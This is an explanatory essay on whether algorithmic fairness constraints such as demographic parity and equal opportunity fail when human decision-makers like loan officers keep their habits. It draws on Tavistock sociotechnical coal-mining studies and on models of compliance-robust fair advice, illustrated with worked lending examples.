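# Joint optimisation and algorithmic fairness: do fairness constraints fail when the human decision process is left unchanged?

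## Fairness constraints and the decisions they are meant to change

The field of algorithmic fairness studies machine learning models that treat some groups of people, such as races or sexes, systematically worse than others. Banks, employers, courts and welfare agencies use models to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a defendant will return for trial. The field's standard remedy is a fairness constraint, a mathematical condition that requires a model's outputs to be alike across groups in some stated respect. In many of these settings, however, the output is only advice to a loan officer, recruiter or judge, who makes the decision.

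Joint optimisation is the principle that the technical part of a work system (its tools and procedures) and the social part (its people, with their roles, routines, incentives and beliefs) need to be designed together, because the best design of each depends on the other. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute drew it from studies of work in the 1950s. A fairness constraint changes only the technical part. Does the principle then imply that the constraint will fail wherever the people, workflow and incentives stay the same, and if so, is that correct?

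### One application, from data to outcome

When someone applies for a loan, they give the bank data, X (income, debts and payment history). A model turns X into a score, R, which rises with the estimated chance of repayment. Applications that score above a threshold chosen by the bank get the recommendation "approve" (Ŷ = 1), and the rest get "decline" (Ŷ = 0). A loan officer looks at the recommendation, often alongside the applicant's file, and makes the decision, D. The outcome, Y, comes months or years later, when the borrower repays (Y = 1) or defaults (Y = 0).

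People act at every stage of this process. They choose what data to collect, and past officers' judgements may have supplied the examples from which the model learned. The fairness constraint applies to R or Ŷ, before the step from Ŷ to D. The textbook chapter *Fairness*, which uses mortgage lending as its running example, recommends that engineers find out early whether their system shows a prediction to an employee or acts on it, for instance by declining the application. Ŷ and D are the same only if the system acts on the prediction itself.

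### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Write A for the applicant's group, with two groups, a and b. Demographic parity requires the same rate of approval in both:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) writes the same condition as one equation per group, setting that group's approval rate equal to the overall rate. It also describes parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice, under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's.

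Equal opportunity comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It asks for equal approval rates only among the people who would in fact repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

A stricter version, equalised odds, adds the same demand for the people who would default.

Some made-up figures show how a bank's cutoffs can meet one of the two main criteria without meeting the other. Each group has 100 applicants. The bank first uses a cutoff of 620 for everyone, then lowers it to 590 for group b.

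| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| **Cutoff 620 for both:** recommended | 50 | 35 |
| of whom would repay | 45 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 35% |
| Approval rate among repayers | 75% | 75% |
| **Cutoff 590 for group b:** recommended | 50 | 50 |
| of whom would repay | 45 | 36 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate among repayers | 75% | 90% |

The single cutoff satisfies equal opportunity here, though with real scores it usually would not, and it misses parity by 15 points. The lower cutoff for group b achieves parity but violates equal opportunity in group b's favour. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to parity. The first is that even a model that predicted repayment perfectly would fail it, since here it would approve 60 in group a and 40 in group b. The second is that a bank could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly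 in the other.

Equal opportunity has its own drawback, which is that a bank cannot check it from its records alone, as it can with parity. The bank has to estimate part of what equal opportunity requires because nobody finds out whether a declined applicant would have repaid.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification* describes three stages at which a fairness constraint can be imposed. Before training, engineers can transform the data so that it no longer carries information about the group. During training, they can build the constraint into the optimisation, which can give the most useful model but requires access to the raw data and the training code. After training, they can adjust only the model's output, typically by setting a separate threshold for each group, as in the lower half of the table. This method works on any model, including one bought from another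 company. A common objection, which lawyers take seriously, is that it uses group membership openly. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an investigation of the American lender Upstart in which the investigators ruled out such techniques and instead searched for a less discriminatory set of input features.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to calculate how fairness constraints would affect a lender's profit and borrowers' access to loans. They took a cutoff of 620, common for prime-rate loans, at which 82% of people do not default on any account, and assumed that the lender breaks even at that rate. Using one cutoff for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, while equal opportunity kept 92.8% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under the single cutoff, black people who would not have defaulted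 had a much harder time qualifying than others who would not have defaulted; under demographic parity, the advantage reversed. The calculation does not include a loan officer. Applicants who score above the cutoff get loans, and the symbol Ŷ denotes both the prediction and the decision.

### The final-decision gap, and three ways to fail

Once an officer stands between the two, there are two gaps to measure. The gap in the model's output is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The final-decision gap puts D in place of Ŷ:

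P(D = 1 | A = a) − P(D = 1 | A = b)

For equal opportunity, both gaps count only the people who would repay. The constraint fixes the output gap. Applicants live with the final-decision gap.

Suppose the bank adopts the lower cutoff for group b, which brings the output gap to zero. The officer can still see the scores, though, and has used a cutoff of 620 for years. The officer therefore declines an applicant with a score of 600 despite the "approve" output, and would do so whatever the applicant's group. All fifteen applicants from group b who scored between 590 and 620 are refused loans, and the final-decision gap returns to 15 points.

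Whether a fairness constraint has failed depends on what the result is compared with. Suppose that before the bank had any model, its officers approved 50% of group a and 30% of group b, a gap of 20 points. If the gap is still 20 points with the constrained model, the constraint has failed in the plainest sense. With the officer who keeps to 620 out of habit, the gap shrinks, but only to 15 points when the constraint was supposed to guarantee zero. This is a failure for a regulator who relied on the guarantee, though an applicant from group b is better off than before the model. In the worst case, the gap grows, for example to 25 points. An argument that constraints "fail" may establish one of these outcomes without establishing the others.

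The choice of baseline also matters. Some studies compare a constrained model with an unconstrained one, and others compare decisions made with and without a model. A constraint can look good in the first comparison and bad in the second if introducing the model caused harm that the constraint only partly reversed.

### How people can undo a constraint

The most direct way for officers to reopen a gap is to override the model's recommendations, though overrides do not always have this effect. If officers reverse the same share of approvals in both groups, and the same share of refusals, equal approval rates stay equal. A gap can reopen when compliance is selective, meaning that officers follow the advice more often for some groups than for others. The chapter *Fairness* cites research by Lally on predictive policing, in which individual police officers tended to use a prediction as a pretext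 for an investigation when it matched their own biases and to ignore it otherwise. The model's fairness made no difference to that habit. It may even have made the habit harder to challenge, since an audited model makes whatever the officers do seem more objective.

Workflow, meaning who sees what and when, is a less visible route. The officer in the example could fall back on the old cutoff of 620 only because the screen displayed the score. If it had shown only the word "approve", the officer could not have applied that cutoff. It also matters which applications go to an officer. The same chapter suggests that a bank might send applications from first-time buyers, people on lower incomes or people with unusual employment to manual review if the model is less accurate for them. This is a sensible protection against the model's errors, but if such applicants come mostly from group b, more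 of group b's decisions rest on an officer's judgement and the constraint covers fewer of them.

Incentives also matter, especially who is blamed for which error. Of the fifteen extra people approved in group b, six would repay and nine would default. An officer who is blamed for bad loans has good reason to refuse all fifteen, and no one will ask about the six who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criterion improves incentives because it moves the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the decision maker, who can respond by investing in better prediction. This works if the decision maker is the bank, but a loan officer cannot commission better data, and the officer's easiest response is the override.

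### Where to draw the boundary

The best-known statement of the general worry is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it, and Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness research has kept this habit. In their view, fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, rather than of the model, which is one component of such a system. They use the term "Framing Trap" for proving that the model is fair without examining the rest of the system.

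Selbst and colleagues use the example of a pretrial hearing. A risk assessment tool estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, but the court decides between release, bail and detention. A vendor might guarantee that racial disparity will stay under some percentage if the court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk. Judges, however, do not follow the scores consistently. Selbst and colleagues argue that a judge who adopts the recommendation only some of the time in effect shifts the threshold, and the guarantee may be much poorer at the shifted threshold. They add that if the judge's departures are themselves biased towards certain kinds of case, the guarantee may not be valid at all.

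Shifting thresholds can undo some fairness constraints but not others. According to *Classification*, if the score is statistically independent of the group, any single cutoff gives equal approval rates, so a judge or loan officer who moves the cutoff by the same amount for everyone keeps those rates equal. Separate thresholds for each group equalise the rates at one pair of cutoffs, and moving both can make the rates unequal, much as the return to 620 did. Biased departures are harder to guard against, because a person who reopens the file or meets the defendant is using information that the constraint never covered.

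Selbst and colleagues add that a tool changes the people around it, which they call the Ripple Effect Trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion by a private company, and their first reaction may not last. Selbst and colleagues propose widening the system's boundary to include at least one social element, such as an institution or a human choice, alongside the technical one. They ask for a model of how judges respond and honesty about which parts of the system a guarantee covers, but they do not assume that anyone can engineer a judge's decisions.

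The complaint about the field's habits has some support. Black and colleagues sorted the research by stage of development and found that it concentrated on statistical modelling, with deployment and monitoring understudied. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) reaches a similar view from the technical side and recommends measuring the fairness of the whole decision process. The argument is right that proving the prediction Ŷ fair does not guarantee that the decision D is fair. But it does not establish whether D will be more or less fair, because a loan officer may override a fair recommendation out of prejudice or catch an unfair one.

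Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, explicitly connect fairness to joint optimisation. They reviewed 310 articles and found that most technical work tests a single classifier in isolation. They also warn against having an employee sign off each decision as a fix, because the employee's judgement is not independent of the algorithm's output. The software steers the employee's attention, and employees tend to rationalise its output instead of checking it. They conclude that nobody can predict a fairer overall system from a fairer technical component alone. Taken strictly, this means that the final-decision gap may shrink, stay the same or grow, and the specification of the model is not enough to work out which. Concluding that the constraint will fail requires a further premise about how people respond to the advice, and the Tavistock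 principle does not obviously contain one.

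## What joint optimisation claims, and what follows from it

The Tavistock researchers developed the principle from studies of British coal mines. The government had recently nationalised the industry, but output was not rising in step with mechanisation. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that miners were leaving for factory jobs and that absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

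### Two ways of working the same coal face

Before mechanisation, small groups of miners were responsible for the whole job of getting coal. The mechanised "longwall" method replaced them with a large team that worked one long face (the exposed wall of coal) over three shifts. Each man did a single task, and supervisors had to coordinate the sequence. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951), Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described how this isolated the men, encouraged absence and led the shifts to blame one another for delays.

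Bamforth had also found a counterexample in a colliery where he used to work. Miners on a new seam had gone back to self-managing groups while using modern equipment, and absence was low and output was high. According to Trist, regional managers feared losing power to such groups, stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper.

The longwall method changed the social side of mining as well as the technical side, bringing new jobs and closer supervision. The founding case of joint optimisation therefore differs from that of a bank that installs a fairness-constrained model but does not change how its loan officers work.

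Quantitative evidence came later, from County Durham. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of two chapters from their 1963 book, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces at neighbouring pits that used the same cutting technology. One was organised conventionally. On the other, which they call "composite", the men could all do several tasks, decided among themselves who did what and shared their pay equally.

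| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38, in 14 separately paid groups | 41, in one group |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |

The explanation lies in how the tasks depended on each other. On the conventional face, the men who undercut the coal were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some for the next group to dig out. The men who shovelled it were paid by the ton and took little care over where they set the roof supports, which another group then had to move. The conventional team spent 32% of its time on work outside the normal cycle, mostly on work that one group had made for another. Nobody objected, because the group that had to do the extra work was paid for it.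 On the composite face such work almost disappeared, and men who finished early went straight to the next task.

The tonnage figures overstate the difference because the composite face had a thicker layer of coal, 26 inches against 21. The percentages of potential allow for this and for the conventional pit's less efficient haulage. Trist and colleagues warn that they compared only one face of each kind, and they claim to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. Trist's later history is less careful, giving the advantage as 25% and describing the two faces as similar in every respect except work organisation. Pay also differed between the faces, so the study cannot separate the effect of self-management from that of a shared bonus.

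A second comparison came closer to a controlled experiment. Trist and colleagues studied two adjacent composite faces with identical equipment, seam conditions and pay agreements. Each man mostly kept to a single job on one face, while the men on the other rotated between jobs. Output differed by only 2 to 3%. Then the seam deteriorated, management deepened the undercut to keep production up, and everyone had more to shift. One-day absences doubled on the face with fixed jobs but stayed about the same on the face with rotation.

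### From "best match" to joint optimisation

The early formulation was that an organisation should look for the best match between its technical and social systems. Fred Emery, a colleague of Trist's, recast this as joint optimisation in the 1960s, during a project on industrial democracy in Norway. Trist's explanation is that the technical system obeys the laws of nature, whereas the social system consists of people with purposes of their own, and neither can turn inputs into outputs without the other. Trying to optimise one alone, he writes, "will result in the suboptimization of the socio-technical whole".

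In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned the idea into nine rules for designers, which Mumford lists in *Socio-technical Design*. One is that managers should specify only what is essential, which in practice often means giving a group clear objectives and letting it choose the method. Others are that the group that experiences a problem should solve it, that information should go first to the people who need to act on it, and that managers should behave as they want staff to behave. The last is that design never ends. The rules are instructions for designers, not predictions about what will happen to an organisation that changes its technology and nothing else.

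### What happened when companies tried it

Trist's history contains many schemes that worked and then ended. In the East Midlands coalfield, self-managing groups achieved unusually high output until the union negotiated special pay for machine operators and management introduced separate bonuses, which split the groups. The conventional system was back within a year or two. Three of four experiments in Norway lasted, but other Norwegian companies did not copy them, although the researchers had expected them to. Mumford concludes that few of the attempts companies made in the 1970s had any long-term success. But a scheme's collapse is poor evidence that it did not work, because managers could have reasons to end a productive arrangement that gave power to the workforce.

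*Sociotechnical Systems* (Pasmore, Francis and colleagues, 1982) reviewed 134 studies and found that most reported improvements, though companies and consultants have more reason to write up successes than failures. *Outcomes of Autonomous Workgroups* (Wall, Kemp and colleagues, 1986) reports a more rigorous test, which followed self-managing groups at a British factory over a long period and measured them against comparison groups. Workers found the job itself more satisfying, but their motivation and performance did not clearly improve. The company did save money, mainly because it needed fewer supervisors.

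Kelly (1978), in *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, had already objected that practitioners rarely redesigned the technology. They rearranged people around the existing machines, which falls short of joint optimisation. The review by Pasmore and colleagues supports this objection, since few of the projects it covered had changed the equipment.

Kelly's objection makes it harder to apply this research to fairness. A fairness constraint changes the technology and leaves the way people work unchanged, whereas most of the Tavistock tradition's evidence comes from doing the reverse. Trist does describe one case in which the technology changed and the working roles did not. A British steel company planned the most modern steelworks in Europe and invited the Tavistock Institute to help work out new roles through workshops with managers, foremen and shop stewards. Construction ran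 late and over budget, the workshops never took place, and the company brought back all the old roles and practices. Trist reports severe consequences but gives no figures, and one anecdote from an advocate of the theory is weak evidence.

### What follows from the principle

"Design both parts together" is an instruction, and an instruction cannot be true or false. The reason for following it can be, and a little notation helps to separate what is true by definition from what needs evidence. Let t stand for the technical design, s for the social design and F(t, s) for the outcome, where a higher number is better. Write s₀ for the social arrangements that already exist. Then:

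max over t and s of F(t, s) ≥ max over t of F(t, s₀)

The search on the left covers every option on the right, plus all the combinations in which s also changes, so its best result cannot be worse. This is the weak reading of joint optimisation: designing both parts together can do at least as well as designing one. It holds in any setting, including coal mining and lending, but the improvement may be zero. If the existing arrangements happen to suit the best technology, changing t alone reaches the best possible outcome, so Trist's "will result" is too strong. The inequality also does not account for the cost of redesign or the possibility that the designers will choose badly.

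Now suppose that the two designs contribute separately to the outcome:

F(t, s) = f(t) + g(s)

Engineers can then maximise f while personnel managers maximise g, and the two departments never need to meet. Replacing an old technology t₀ with a new one t₁ adds f(t₁) − f(t₀) whatever the staff do. If the world were like this, a fairness constraint would have the same effect in every bank and courtroom, and joint optimisation would be pointless advice. The principle therefore depends on an empirical claim, which is that t and s interact. With s₁ for a new social arrangement, the size of the interaction is:

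[F(t₁, s₁) − F(t₀, s₁)] − [F(t₁, s₀) − F(t₀, s₀)]

This is the benefit of the new technology under the new arrangements minus its benefit under the old ones. It is zero when the effects of the technology and the arrangements are additive.

Separate design can be safe even when the interaction is large. If a new machine doubles a good team's output and raises a bad team's by a tenth, engineers can safely choose it without asking which team will use it. Choosing without asking is a mistake if the machine that is better for one team is worse for the other.

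The main comparison in the mining research kept the technology the same and changed the organisation, so it measured F(t₀, s₁) − F(t₀, s₀). It shows that organisation mattered, but the additive formula could produce the same figures. The two composite faces provide better evidence of an interaction, because a similar increase in workload raised absence under one organisation and not under the other. However, the change was in workload more than in technology, and the comparison involved only two teams.

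### A two-by-two example

The bank whose officers keep to the old cutoff of 620 can illustrate an interaction for fairness. Suppose the officers apply that cutoff only when they can see the score, and otherwise follow the recommendation. The table gives the final-decision gap in percentage points, so lower is better here.

| | Single cutoff | Lower cutoff for group b |
|---|---|---|
| Officers see the score | 15 | 15 |
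| Officers see only the recommendation | 15 | 0 |

Neither the constraint nor the new screen achieves anything alone, but together they close the gap. If their effects were additive, the combination would achieve nothing either, so all 15 points come from the interaction.

This result depends on the habit that the example gave the officers, so it does not establish the strong reading, that a fairness constraint fails whenever the human process is left unchanged. If officers at a second bank have always followed the recommendation without checking the score, the constraint takes the gap from 15 points to zero with no change to their process. At a third hypothetical bank, officers also followed the old model, but they resent the lower cutoff. They recheck every approval in group b and refuse 20 of the 50, which leaves 30 approvals against 50 in group a. The gap is then 20 points, so this bank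 would have done better to keep the unconstrained model, which had a gap of 15.

All three banks left their human process unchanged. An interaction between t and s is compatible with each of their results, so it cannot imply the strong reading unless the existing habits and incentives of staff always cancel the constraint. Neither Trist's argument nor Cherns's rules include this premise. Trist's claim is also about falling short of the best possible outcome, and a system can fall short of it and still improve. If officers refuse only 5 of the 15 extra applicants from group b, ten more people get loans and the gap falls from 15 points to 5, even though the bank misses the optimum.

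Joint optimisation does imply the conditional reading, that the effect of a constraint on final decisions depends on how people respond to it, but only if the interaction exists for fairness as well as for coal mining. The mining studies could not show that it does.

### What would count against each reading

A single well-documented workplace could refute the strong reading if its staff, workflow and incentives stayed the same after the constraint was introduced. If "fail" means that the gap in final decisions does not shrink, the constraint would have to narrow that gap. If "fail" means missing the guarantee, the gap would have to reach the promised level. A defender could instead claim that constraints usually fail, but settling that would take a representative sample of workplaces.

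To refute the conditional reading, researchers would need to find that the same constraint changes the final-decision gap by the same amount however staff respond. The cleanest test would randomly assign both the model and the human arrangement and fill all four cells of the table. A study that compares a constrained model with an unconstrained one under a single arrangement fills only one row, so it can test the strong reading but not the conditional one.

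The conditional reading has its own weakness, because it can explain any result after the fact. Its defenders can say that staff cooperated when a constraint works and that staff resisted when it doesn't. To make the reading worth testing, its defenders have to specify in advance which responses will reopen a gap. Two candidates are selective compliance and a visible score, both of which researchers can observe without knowing the final result.

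No result could refute the weak reading, because it follows from the definition of a maximum. A practical version of it, that redesigning both parts is worth the extra cost, could turn out to be false.

### People outside the system

According to Trist, the outcomes Tavistock researchers had in mind were economic performance and job satisfaction, which concern the organisation and the people who work in it. They did not include equal treatment of applicants, the people a fairness constraint is meant to benefit.

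Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, makes this criticism from within the sociotechnical tradition. Herrmann compared eight rules of thumb for evaluating sociotechnical systems with the themes in 18 papers on human-centred AI. The rules cover things such as visible workflows, flexible tasks and a balance between effort and benefit, but none is devoted to fairness, which is a separate theme in the AI guidelines. Herrmann concludes that the tradition underestimates fairness because its methods focus on the interests of people inside the system. The paper suggests adding a principle of "value implantation", by which staff would come to see fairness to outsiders as part of their own responsibility.

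The weak reading still holds if a designer puts the final-decision gap into F, because the mathematics does not depend on whose interests F measures. The evidence from the mines is harder to transfer, because miners on the composite face felt the effects of their own mistakes. If one shift left a mess, the same men might have to clear it up the next week, and everyone's bonus suffered. Loan officers who wrongly refuse someone from group b feel no such effect, so Cherns's rule that a group should solve the problems it experiences cannot help here.

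Some of the classic advice may work against applicants. Cherns wanted managers to leave methods to the staff and to send information to the people who act on it. In the example, the gap closed because the bank hid the score from its officers, which took away information and discretion. Officers might reasonably think this made their jobs worse. If F includes good jobs for officers as well as equal treatment for applicants, someone has to decide how much weight to give each, and the principle of joint optimisation doesn't specify this.

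The theory may also not cover every institution that fairness researchers study. Trist reports that Emery proposed to reserve "socio-technical" for organisations that depend directly on equipment and materials for their output, and to exclude institutions whose main purpose is to maintain values, norms or the social structure. A criminal court looks more like the excluded kind. Trist allows for mixed cases, such as hospitals, so the theory could still apply to courts, but the coal studies are a weaker guide to courts than to a lender's back office.

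### Modelling the whole system

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, reaches a similar position without relying on the Tavistock studies. Narayanan argues that fairness defined as a statistical property of the algorithm has only a tenuous connection with what happens to people. On this argument, nobody can assess the fairness of the whole decision-making system by looking at the algorithm, because that would take a model of the organisation that decides, the people it decides about and the society around them.

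Officials often discover what they value only by comparing specific policies, and case workers have discretion because no policy foresees every case. Narayanan therefore rejects the common picture of organisations in which senior people set the goals, someone turns these into a policy and front-line staff carry it out faithfully. Narayanan wants researchers to study how a tool affects its users, such as whether it helps them notice their own bias and whether they know when to override it. Narayanan also points to changes that can improve fairness without altering the model, such as more outreach to under-represented groups before hiring starts. On this view, a fairness metric is useful for diagnosing a problem but should not be imposed as a constraint.

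This is a good case for measuring final decisions, but it does not support the strong reading. If the connection between model and outcome is tenuous, a constraint may help, do nothing or cause harm. Narayanan accepts that in a few cases the problem could more or less be understood as a discriminatory algorithm, and that companies and governments were generally willing to fix or mitigate it. For example, a British police force changed its risk assessment tool because of concern that it was flagging too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

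In *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (2024), Xu and Gao try to bring outsiders into the theory by replacing joint optimisation with "human-centered joint optimization", which counts human well-being and values alongside system performance. They apply it at four levels: individual pairings of people and AI, organisations, ecosystems of organisations, and society. This answers Herrmann's complaint, since a loan applicant is now inside the boundary, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Researchers can tell whether s stayed the same when it means a screen layout or a bonus scheme. If it includes society, something in it has always changed, so no study could establish that a constraint operated in an otherwise unchanged human system.

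## Mathematical models of fair advice and human response

The builder of a mathematical model has to write down how people respond before calculating the gap, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards. The model can also cover advice that is unfair in isolation. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) points out that such advice may still leave decisions no worse than they were without it.

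### Following the advice for one group only

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, build their model from three parts. The human policy, H(x, g), is the rate at which officers approved applicants with characteristics x in group g before they had any advice. The algorithmic policy, M(x, g), is the rate at which the model recommends approval. The compliance function, c(x, g), is 1 where officers adopt the advice and 0 where they keep to their own judgement. The final approval rate is then:

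M(x, g) if c(x, g) = 1, and H(x, g) if c(x, g) = 0

Ge and colleagues label the groups 0 and 1, and officers already favour group 1. Their main measure of fairness is equal opportunity, so the approval rates below count only applicants who would repay.

In this example, officers approve 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 and ignore all other differences between applicants. One model recommends 80% of each group and another recommends 50% of each, so both are fair in isolation. The table shows the final approval rate for each group and the gap in percentage points.

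| Officers follow the advice for | Advice: 80% for both | Advice: 50% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 40% and 60%, gap 20 | 40% and 60%, gap 20 |
| Group 0 only | 80% and 60%, gap 20 (reversed) | 50% and 60%, gap 10 |
| Group 1 only | 40% and 80%, gap 40 | 40% and 50%, gap 10 |
| Both groups | 80% and 80%, gap 0 | 50% and 50%, gap 0 |

With the 80% model, officers who accept the advice only for group 1 double the gap. Nobody in group 0 loses a loan, but all the extra approvals go to group 1, which was already ahead. With the 50% model, no pattern of compliance can widen the gap.

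### Following the advice equally often for both groups

Officers might instead follow the advice on a fixed share of cases, p, chosen without regard to the applicant. Each group's final rate is then a mixture:

final rate = p × (advised rate) + (1 − p) × (old rate)

Subtracting group 0's rate from group 1's gives:

final gap = p × (gap in the advice) + (1 − p) × (old gap)

Fair advice has no gap, so the first term disappears and the final gap is (1 − p) times the old one. If officers follow the advice 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 6, whether the model recommends 80% of each group or 50%. The bank achieves this without retraining officers or changing their screens or bonuses. This is the most favourable case for a fairness constraint, although the gap reaches zero only if officers always comply.

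The gap can shrink even if the two compliance rates differ. Let p₀ and p₁ be the rates at which officers follow the 80% model for groups 0 and 1. Group 0's final rate is 40 + 40p₀ and group 1's is 60 + 20p₁, so the gap is 20 + 20p₁ − 40p₀. The gap exceeds its original 20 points only if p₁ is more than twice p₀. Officers who comply 40% of the time for group 0 and 60% for group 1 are selective, but they still reduce the gap to 16 points.

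Some evidence suggests that people give advice a constant weight. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which participants predicted demand. They tended to take a constant weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, even when they had private information that should have changed the weight. Ge and colleagues show that such averaging has the same effect in their model as following the advice at random. But the experiments tested only demand prediction, so they cannot show whether people give the same weight to advice about two social groups.

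Equal compliance rates are also not quite enough for fairness, because the outcome depends on which recommendations officers follow. In a contrived example, half the applicants in each group are salaried and half are self-employed. Officers on their own approve 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 in both occupations. The model recommends approving 20% of salaried and 80% of self-employed applicants in group 0, and the reverse in group 1, so it averages 50% in each group and is fair in isolation. Officers then follow its advice only for salaried applicants, whatever their group. Group 0's approval rate falls to 30% (the average of 20% and 40%) and group 1's rises to 70%. The gap doubles from 20 to 40 points, although officers followed the advice for exactly half of each group and never considered group membership.

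### Advice that cannot widen the gap

Designers can estimate the human policy from past decisions, but they cannot observe compliance until the model is in use, when the harm may already have happened. Ge and colleagues therefore look for advice that is safe under every possible compliance function. They call advice "compliance-robustly fair" if no pattern of compliance can make the final gap larger than the officers' old gap. Their first theorem establishes that advice has this property if and only if it meets three conditions:

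- For every kind of applicant in group 0, the advised approval rate is at least as high as the officers' old rate.
- For every kind of applicant in group 1, the advised rate is no higher than the old rate.
- The gap in the advice itself is no larger than the old gap.

If these conditions hold, every final decision uses either the old rate or the advised one. Group 0's rate can therefore only rise and group 1's can only fall, so the gap in group 1's favour cannot grow. Group 0 might overtake group 1, but its lead is largest when officers follow all the advice, and the third condition limits that lead to the size of the old gap.

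The conditions are also necessary. If the model recommended a lower approval rate than the officers' existing one for even one kind of applicant in group 0, officers could follow it for those applicants alone and widen the gap. The model for salaried and self-employed applicants breaks the rule in this way, because it recommends approving 20% of salaried applicants in group 0 when officers already approved 40%. When applicants differ only by group, a model that recommends the same rate for both groups meets the conditions exactly when that rate lies between the two human rates, here 40% and 60%, so 50% is safe but 80% is not.

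All these applicants would repay, so more good borrowers in both groups would get loans if officers always followed the 80% model. However, the guarantee rules that model out because it raises group 1's rate. The 50% model is safe, but it closes part of the gap by refusing people in group 1 who would have repaid. A model that recommended 60% for both groups would be equally safe and would not reduce lending to group 1, though fewer good borrowers would get loans than if officers followed the 80% model.

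A corollary is that if officers already treat the groups equally, the only robust advice is to repeat what they already do. Suppose they approve 50% of each group and a model recommends approving 60% of each. If they follow the model for only one group, they create a gap of 10 percentage points. A bank with fair but inaccurate officers therefore cannot give them useful advice without some risk to fairness.

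The guarantee also depends on knowing the old rates. If each estimate could be wrong by up to ε, the final gap could exceed the old one by as much as 4ε, so errors of two percentage points could add eight points to the gap. Ge and colleagues prove that the risk extends beyond equal opportunity. Under a broad class of fairness measures that includes demographic parity and equalised odds, advice can be at least as fair as the officers and still make the final decisions less fair.

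### Fairness, accuracy and safety together

A bank usually wants advice that is both fair and more accurate than its officers. Ge and colleagues prove that sometimes no model can be fair in isolation, robust to compliance and at least as accurate as the people it advises. In one version of their example, 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 would repay, and officers approve 90% and 5%. The model cannot distinguish between applicants in the same group, so a fair model has to recommend the same approval rate for both groups. Its average squared error is then at least 0.25, compared with about 0.09 for the officers.

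This example proves the result but illustrates it weakly. It does not involve robustness, because any fair model in it is less accurate than the officers, however they respond to the model. A different set of made-up figures produces a conflict that involves all three properties. A quarter of applicants belong to group 0, where 48% would repay, and the rest belong to group 1, where 80% would. Officers approve 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. Error means the average squared difference between a group's approval rate and its true repayment rate.

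| Approval rates (group 0, group 1) | Gap | Safe under any compliance? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone: 40%, 60% | 20 | n/a | 0.032 |
| Advice: 48%, 60% | 12 | Yes | 0.030 |
| Advice: 60%, 60% | 0 | Yes | 0.034 |
| Advice: 72%, 72% | 0 | No | 0.019 |

In this example, no model can be fair, accurate enough and robust to officers who follow its advice selectively, though a model can have any two of these properties. The fair rates that are accurate enough are above 60%, where selective officers could use them to widen the gap. Ge and colleagues show that one model can have all three properties in other cases, if the most accurate policy is already fair and the officers' errors are of a kind that robust advice can correct.

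They conclude that it may be better to choose advice that is accurate and robust but not fair in isolation, which in the table means recommending 48% and 60%. They also simulated robust advice using sentencing data from Virginia. The robust advice in the table protects group 0 against the worst officers, but it leaves a gap of 12 points even when officers follow it perfectly. A bank that has good reason to expect similar compliance in both groups would do better with one of the fair models.

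### Does designing around people refute joint optimisation?

Robust advice cannot widen the gap, even though it leaves the officers' habits, workflow and incentives unchanged. When officers follow fair advice equally often for everyone, the gap shrinks. Both results contradict the strong reading if "fail" means that a constraint leaves the gap unchanged or widens it, but they are compatible with the milder claim that the constraint will miss its target. Ge and colleagues point out that officers can always ignore all the advice, so if they were unfair before, no model can guarantee a fair result. A designer who controls only the advice can therefore guarantee at most that the gap will not widen.

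Whether this counts against joint optimisation depends on which part of the principle is at stake. In the earlier notation, the designer varies the technology, t, and keeps the social arrangements at s₀. Trist criticised this one-sided approach, and it does fall short of the best outcome. But the designer could choose rates of 48% and 60% only by studying what the officers already did, and a bank with different officers would need different advice. Robust advice therefore fits the idea behind joint optimisation, that the best technical design depends on the people who use it. It is also a counterexample to the belief that the people must change before the technology can help.

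The model also includes the interaction that the principle requires. Rearranging the formula for partial compliance gives a final rate of H + p(M − H), in which the officers' response, p, multiplies the proposed change. New advice has no effect if p is 0 and its full effect if p is 1, so the contributions of the advice and the officers are not simply additive. This supports the conditional reading only as a matter of logic, because Ge and colleagues assumed this structure rather than observing it in a bank.

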